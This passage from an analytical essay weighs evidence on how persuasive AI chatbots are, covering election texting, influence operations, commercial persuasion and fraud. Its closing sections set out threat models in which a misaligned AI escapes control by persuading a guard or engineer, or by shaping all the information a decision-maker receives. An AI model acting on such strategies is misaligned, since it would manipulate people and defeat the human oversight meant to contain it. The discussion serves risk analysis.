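The campaign may still find the texts worth sending. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Counting both, they estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. However, they found traditional methods easier to expand, and cheaper arguments don't help a campaign much once it runs out of people willing to read them.

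### What the election results can show

Tadepalli also looks for AI persuasion in the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. If the ads had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

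This is good evidence that AI-generated advertisements didn't produce a huge late swing to the Republicans, but very weak evidence about anything smaller. Nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without the advertisements, and voters were also reacting to the economy, the president and other news. An effect of 0.24 points would be too small to detect given a polling error of four points. Even an effect of 2 points could have occurred if something else had moved voters 6 points the other way.

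Advertising that persuaded people in September would already have affected the October polls, so it wouldn't appear as a gap between the final polls and the result. Struggling candidates may also spend more on new methods, so a method that helps them a little could still be associated with losing.

The argument also conflates AI-generated advertisements with AI conversations. In an advertisement, AI makes the video or image cheaper to produce, but the viewer can't question it or argue with it. The experiments in which AI did best involved conversations. The texting campaigns were closer to those experiments, but they reached so few people that even a persuasive chatbot would have had no visible effect on the totals.

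A campaign could learn much more by choosing at random which voters to text, then comparing turnout and survey answers between everyone it texted and everyone it didn't. The comparison would have to include people who ignored the messages, because counting only those who replied would repeat the experiments' main weakness, which is that they included only people who were willing to talk.

### Propaganda without readers

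Governments that run covert propaganda have fewer scruples than most campaigns, and they can keep trying for years. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on Russian, Chinese and Iranian influence operations that used ChatGPT. By Tadepalli's account, the first report covered five operations and rated their spread on the six-level Breakout Scale. None scored above 2, meaning none gained a real audience. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

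This can be reconciled with the survey in which GPT-3's articles had 83% of the effect of real propaganda. Researchers showed the articles to the survey's respondents, while the propagandists had to find their own readers. Together the two results suggest that the work of writing propaganda, which AI removed, was not holding propagandists back very much.

OpenAI's reports can cover only the operations it catches. They would miss one that used a freely downloadable model or hid well enough to escape notice. The first report is also from 2024, before the models that beat champion debaters. The Breakout Scale measures reach, so a low score doesn't show that the messages failed to persuade the few people who saw them.

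In Tadepalli's other, more recent example, a watchdog group called the Midas Project found hundreds of fake accounts that argued against export controls and for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that an unknown account with a slick one-liner has ever changed anyone's mind. This is plausible but only an impression, and people don't always notice or remember what influenced them.

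The Zurich researchers' bots did get results on Reddit, but only with people who had asked to be challenged.

### Is getting attention part of the skill?

Tadepalli, Linch and Simon all think AI persuades much better in experiments than in the real world. They explain the gap differently, and their explanations lead to different expectations about future models.

Tadepalli calls experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention, may not hold their beliefs very strongly, and tend to treat the AI as a trustworthy source. Door-to-door canvassers, by contrast, have to deal with people who don't want to talk to them. Tadepalli takes this as a warning about AI progress generally. Many important tasks are hard to score, and persuasion is a rare case where study scores can be compared with real-world results. If a model can beat every expert in the study but achieve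 little outside it, high scores on other hard-to-score tasks, such as parts of AI research, may also be misleading.

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, says that getting people's attention is hard, and so is changing a view they already hold. Simon thinks these bottlenecks will limit AI persuasion "for the foreseeable future — for good and ill". They hinder a health service that wants to help people quit smoking as well as a propagandist.

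Linch is less sure that AI has the skill. On Linch's broad definition of persuasion, a system that can win an argument but can't get anyone to listen is only a mediocre persuader. Linch allows for some notable real-world exceptions, and for abilities that experiments may miss because practical and ethical constraints limit what researchers can try.

This disagreement is partly about what the word "persuasion" means and partly about what would happen if models improved. If attracting attention is a skill, better models may learn it, as some people have. If the limit is the time people have for messages from strangers, better models won't give them more, and thousands of competing bots will make each one easier to ignore. The evidence from 2026 fits both explanations. A 1.7% response rate could mean that the chatbot wrote dull opening messages, or that hardly anyone answers political texts.

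### When people come to the chatbot

The argument about attention applies best to strangers who contact people uninvited, but people often go to chatbots with questions. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information, and that chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they used them to search for information.

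Kalla's covert chatbot had its users' attention but had to wait for the relevant subject to come up. A voter who asks a chatbot which candidate to choose has already raised the subject, so Kalla's result may understate what a biased chatbot could do in the week before an election. A better test would repeat the experiment during a campaign, with people who use the chatbot to decide how to vote.

Shopping offers similar opportunities for covert persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied 2,012 people who chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot, without knowing that some of the books were sponsored. Companies have a growing financial incentive to put this kind of influence into conversations, and they can do so without interrupting anyone.

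Another reply to the sceptics is that people may come to trust a chatbot over months or years. Barnes described such a companion in 2021, with as much influence as a charismatic partner. Kalla's experiment counts against the simplest version of this idea, because eight weeks of contact did not produce a large effect. But the participants were using a chatbot built for a study, not relying on a companion for comfort and advice. A companion could also raise a subject first, while Kalla's chatbot waited for an opening in the conversation. The campaign to keep GPT-4o shows that people can become strongly attached to a chatbot, but not that it can change their politics.

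### When a few people are enough

Fraud can be profitable even when its average effect is small. Suppose a criminal's chatbot contacts a million people and gets the same response rates as the texting campaign. About 17,000 people reply, and 15% of those, or 2,550, stay engaged for an hour. If 1 in 100 of them then sends the criminal 2,000 dollars, about 25 people lose a total of roughly 51,000 dollars. The average loss across everyone contacted is 5 cents, so an experiment that measured the average would find almost nothing, even though the criminal would have profited and some victims might have lost their savings.

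A campaign needs many votes and usually has opponents who answer its arguments. A criminal can ignore everyone who hangs up, and may isolate the rest from anyone who would warn them. This makes fraud a more likely early use of AI persuasion than swinging a national election. But this conclusion depends on the 1 in 100 figure, which is invented. GPT-4 could already draft realistic phishing emails in 2023, but that doesn't show how many people would send money.

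An AI that wanted to escape human control might need to persuade only one well-placed person. Response rates among voters are irrelevant to this case, because the guard in the AI-box games has to stay in the conversation, and an engineer who works with a model all day gives it plenty of attention without being required to. Kalla's open conversation is a closer comparison than the covert chatbot, since a guard knows that the AI may want something. But we can't infer from a shift of 21 percentage points on an economic policy how many guards would break a rule they had promised to keep.

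The forum discussion of *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a more extreme possibility, in which an AI could target a decision-maker along with their close allies, constituents and social media, and so influence nearly all the information they see. One contributor doubts that the truth would prevail, because people seldom adopt a view when many intelligent people they trust believe something else.

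Human advisers already have some of this access. They often know far more than the politicians they advise and can slant what they report, yet politicians still overrule them, partly because rival advisers disagree. That protection weakens if the rivals all rely on the same AI, or if the subject becomes so technical that nobody else can follow it. The plan to have a second person approve an AI's release has a similar weakness. Someone who has never talked to the AI is a good check only if the AI hasn't shaped the reports they read.
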